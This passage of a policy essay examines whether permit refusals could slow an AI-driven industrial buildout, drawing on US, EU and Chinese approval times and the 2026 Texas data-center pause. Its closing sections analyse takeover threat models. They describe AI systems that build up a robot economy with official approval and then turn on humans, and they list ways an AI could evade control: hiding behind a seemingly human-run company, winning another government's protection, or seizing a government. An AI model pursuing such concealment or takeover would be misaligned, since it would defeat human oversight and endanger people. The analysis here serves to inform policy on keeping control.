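A permit refusal stops a project at that site for as long as the refusal stands. If authorities turned down half of all applications at random, builders could compensate by filing twice as many. Extra applications don't help when refusals come all at once, as they do under a statewide ban. Binder's tables can represent a slow permit as a longer construction delay, but they can't represent a refusal.

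### Approval times in the United States, Europe and China

The best-known cause of permitting delay in the United States is the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must complete before they approve a project with major effects. The median statement took about three and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and 2.2 years in 2024, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. A 2023 law set a deadline of two years. Many factories on private land don't need a statement, but mines and power lines in the western states often do because the federal government owns so much of the land there.

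Power lines are among the slowest projects because they cross so many owners' land. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 900 kilometers from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and began construction in 2023. Meanwhile, China built a line nearly four times as long, from Xinjiang to Anhui, in about three years. American mines take an average of 19 to 29 years to go from discovery to production, depending on the estimate, though that includes exploration and studies as well as permits.

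Several changes in 2025 made federal approval faster. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court revived a planned railway in Utah. A lower court had blocked it because the environmental review did not fully examine the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices ruled that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs, which leaves opponents fewer ways to stop a project in federal court. Congress then let developers pay 125 percent of the expected cost of a review to get a full environmental impact statement within a year.

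The Interior Department went further, citing an energy emergency to cut its target for full environmental impact statements to about 28 days and for shorter reviews to about 14. In May 2025 it approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. The site had been mined before, and the project would disturb little new ground, so this approval is a poor guide to how fast the department could approve a large copper mine. But it shows that much of the usual review time comes from procedure, which a government can change.

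Faster permitting now has support in both American parties. According to an essay in Persuasion, Democrats grew more interested after they passed large infrastructure and climate laws and saw that permitting could delay or stop green projects too. But even if federal reviews get faster, states and counties can still refuse to issue their own permits.

The European Union has set deadlines for permit decisions. Authorities have 27 months to decide on mines that the EU has labeled strategic and 15 months for processing plants. The limit is one year for onshore wind and solar farms in areas that governments have marked out for them. These are legal limits, and actual decision times may be quite different.

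In China, the state or village collectives own the land, and few opponents can use the courts to delay a project that officials want. This may partly explain why Chinese factories open in about half the time Western ones take, but the available figures don't separate approval time from construction time.

### The Texas pause on data centers

Texas shows how quickly a government that welcomes AI development can change course. Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter" of AI development in 2025, according to E&E News' *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar*. Applications then came in faster than the state could study them. In the first quarter of 2026, nearly 200 large electricity users asked to join the Texas grid, more than three times as many as in all of 2024, the radio program Texas Standard reports. That is about twelve times the 2024 rate, which is faster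 growth than doubling every year.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), planned to study the largest requests to connect to the grid in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. By June the requests totaled 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it for data centers, as Walton reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). By August they had reached 474 gigawatts, and the large data centers alone would have needed nearly five times the state's record demand.

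On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals for data centers until the state had audited their power and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbors. Regulators had already sent questions about power and water to 377 companies and received 28 replies, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

About 300 large data centers faced possible delays under the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The order did not cover many other projects, either because they were in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid or because they generate all their own power. Chevron, for example, had announced a gas plant in West Texas that would supply only a Microsoft data center.

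But a gas plant still needs an air permit. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits of any kind for data centers. He set no end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). A self-powered site that lacked permits could therefore no longer avoid the pause by staying off the grid. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still getting through. The agency said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its electronic filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

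Abbott lost re-election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Two weeks later, the environmental agency said it was reviewing permits again, after a halt of about eight weeks. It soon issued SpaceX a permit for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

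The pause on grid approvals went on longer. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that in early December, four months after the order, ERCOT had answers from 95 percent of the projects but had not finished the audit. ERCOT expected to finish by December 10 and present the findings a week later. Hinojosa, who was due to take office in January, still planned a moratorium. The investment bank TD Cowen expected the resumed permits to strengthen calls for her to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

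A four-month pause would hardly affect an industrial buildout if everyone knew it would end on time, but Texas developers had no assurance that theirs would. The National Law Review advised their lenders to plan for open-ended delays.

Texas counties had much less power to refuse. Hood County received eight proposals in ten months and had no authority to reject any of them, according to Martinez (2026). In May 2026, Hill County banned data center construction for a year, but it dropped the ban after being sued, according to E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*. A county can refuse a project only if the state has given it the power to do so, so local opposition in a place like rural Texas may do little to stop a buildout that the state government supports.

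### The argument that rules cannot hold

Binder expects regulation to slow a robot buildout but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and a place that allowed it would be far richer within a few years. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, Binder expects that some other country would allow the buildout, so they would have to indefinitely prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them.

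Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion about rules on AI itself, such as limits on large training runs or bans on using AI for particular jobs. Governments would have to enforce these rules worldwide, possibly for decades, with more and more surveillance as better software and chips made powerful AI cheaper to train. They expect the result to resemble nuclear arms control, which has not fully stopped more countries from getting the bomb.

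During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of textile and other machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. England eventually repealed the bans as futile.

This argument is stronger for software than for heavy industry. Better algorithms may let a developer train the same AI on a tenth of the chips, but they don't make a copper mine or a steelworks easier to hide. A spinning machine was also much easier to smuggle out of Lancashire than a lithography machine would be, since a lithography machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to install it. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. A rule that collapsed after ten years would fail that test, but it would still give other countries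 a long time to prepare.

### The argument that restraint could work

A robot buildout needs large sites, ports and power lines, all visible by satellite. It also depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China makes nearly all rare earth magnets. Limiting the buildout might therefore not require every country's agreement at first. If the few governments that control these suppliers refused to export, a permissive country would have to recreate the missing industries before it could grow quickly. Export controls have already kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China for years, and China's licensing of magnet exports disrupted foreign carmakers within weeks.

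This leverage would fade as other countries built their own suppliers. The United States and China also have the most to gain from racing each other, so they may be the least likely to use the leverage for restraint.

A permissive country's size also matters. If it had 1 percent of the world's industry and doubled it every year while industry elsewhere didn't grow, it would match the rest of the world in under seven years, which supports Binder's argument. But it would still be small for the first few years, and its neighbors could refuse to trade with it or threaten it.

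Governments have also given up profitable technologies before. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land for more than fifty years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that countries have restrained nuclear power, but argue that AI offers far more money and a military advantage, so the temptation to develop it would be closer to that of nuclear weapons. That seems right for a government that fears a rival, but it is less clear for a Texas county whose residents would live with the noise while most of the profits went elsewhere.

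The Texas record partly supports both sides. The state courted data centers until their number turned voters in both parties against them. If rapid growth creates its own opponents, the places that first approve data centers may later refuse them, and Binder's permissive states could become fewer as the buildout spreads. But most of the restrictions had gaps or did not last. New York's statewide moratorium goes further and will be a better test of whether a refusal can last while developers build in neighboring states.

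### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth. A country with such a government could lose the race to AGI and still end up with the largest industrial base. One source of such an advantage would be that a government with few checks on its power can clear land and overrule local objections.

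The first few years would matter most, because if approvals delayed a democracy's start by two years more than its rival's, and each doubled its output every year once it started, the democracy would have only a quarter of its rival's output. Even with better AI, it would have to grow faster than its rival to catch up.

But authoritarian governments can also refuse permission. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China stopped approving new nuclear reactors for about a year and a half. A ruler might also hesitate to let robots replace millions of workers in a few years, or to hand whole industries to AI systems that officials did not fully control, and a ruler's refusal is harder to appeal than a county's. Democracies have expanded industry very quickly in wartime, so the authoritarian advantage may be largest when no emergency has persuaded voters to give their own governments the same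 powers.

### Ways around slow permits and refusals

A capable AI system could answer the more than 250 questions in ERCOT's audit, model a project's noise and design its cooling system in an afternoon. Preparing applications this quickly would help most where builders spend months on paperwork. Where officials are the bottleneck, faster applications would only lengthen the queue, as they would have in Texas after the environmental agency went back to paper. Officials could use AI to read the applications, though legislators would have to decide how far to trust it. Opponents could use AI too, and a neighbor who cannot afford a lawyer today could file a detailed objection to every project in the county.

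Legislatures could speed up permitting by shortening deadlines or approving whole classes of identical plants in advance. Such reforms take time to pass, and courts may strike down hasty approvals. They also need support from the same voters who object to the plants. AGI might change those voters' minds by increasing the benefits they receive, for example if states paid residents a share of the profits.

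A special economic zone avoids some permitting and land-rights obstacles by changing the rules in one place. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, both the United States and China create such zones so that companies can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. A government would settle land ownership and environmental rules once for the whole zone, and builders could then start any number of factories without separate approvals. This suits factories and data centers, but mines have to be where the ore is, and the zone would still need power lines and railways across land outside it, so its factories could still lack metal.

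Wartime powers would apply more widely. Governments can take private land if they pay for it, and the American Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of other orders. The act could move a robot maker to the front of the queue for turbines, but it does not by itself grant an environmental permit. Courts can limit emergency powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A president racing a rival to build robots would have a stronger case if Congress had approved the powers beforehand.

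Relocation helps most when a project isn't tied to a particular site. A data center developer blocked by ERCOT could consider El Paso or another state, but a company refused permission to mine a deposit has to find another one.

Together, these methods could remove most delays in a country where the government wants the buildout and the courts and voters accept it. They do much less if the national government refuses.

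### Building with a government or against one

All these methods assume that the AI works through people with the authority to approve projects. A consenting government can change laws, take land, and send police to protect a construction site. An AI system advising such a government could speed up the buildout without breaking any rule. It might also be pursuing its own goals. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems build up a robot economy with official approval and turn on humans only once they no longer need them. Permits would offer little protection then, because the officials issuing them would believe that the factories served the country.

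An AI system acting against a government could ignore the permit rules, but officials could cut off its power, block its deliveries and send soldiers to the site. It would first need land that it could hold against force. A factory large enough to matter would take months to build in full view, and it would depend on suppliers who could stop selling. Weapons might protect the site, but making enough of them would require the industrial base that the AI system was trying to build.

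An AI system might escape this circle by hiding behind a company that appeared to be under human control, by winning the protection of another government, or by taking over a government first. In each case it would get land and permits through human institutions, at least until it could defend itself. Refusing or revoking permission is therefore most useful early in the buildout, while humans still control the police, the power supply and the ports, because nobody could enforce the decision afterward.

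Texas could provide unusually good evidence on whether industry simply moves. Researchers could follow the 465 projects in the audit for three years and record how many connected to the grid, built their own power plants, opened in another state or were dropped. They would have to exclude speculative projects, which might have been dropped anyway. If most of the serious ones opened elsewhere within a year or so, Binder would be right about competition between American states. If most waited or gave up, refusals would be a stronger limit than he allows. The data may be hard to get, because ERCOT will publish individual answers only from developers who agree. According to KEDT, only six projects had said they were open to this by early December.

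Evidence about whole countries will take longer to appear. The clearest case would be a government that kept refusing robot factories through two or three elections, or a change of ruler, while a neighbor allowed them and grew visibly richer. It might still be true that some country would always allow them, but that would no longer show that every other country had to follow.
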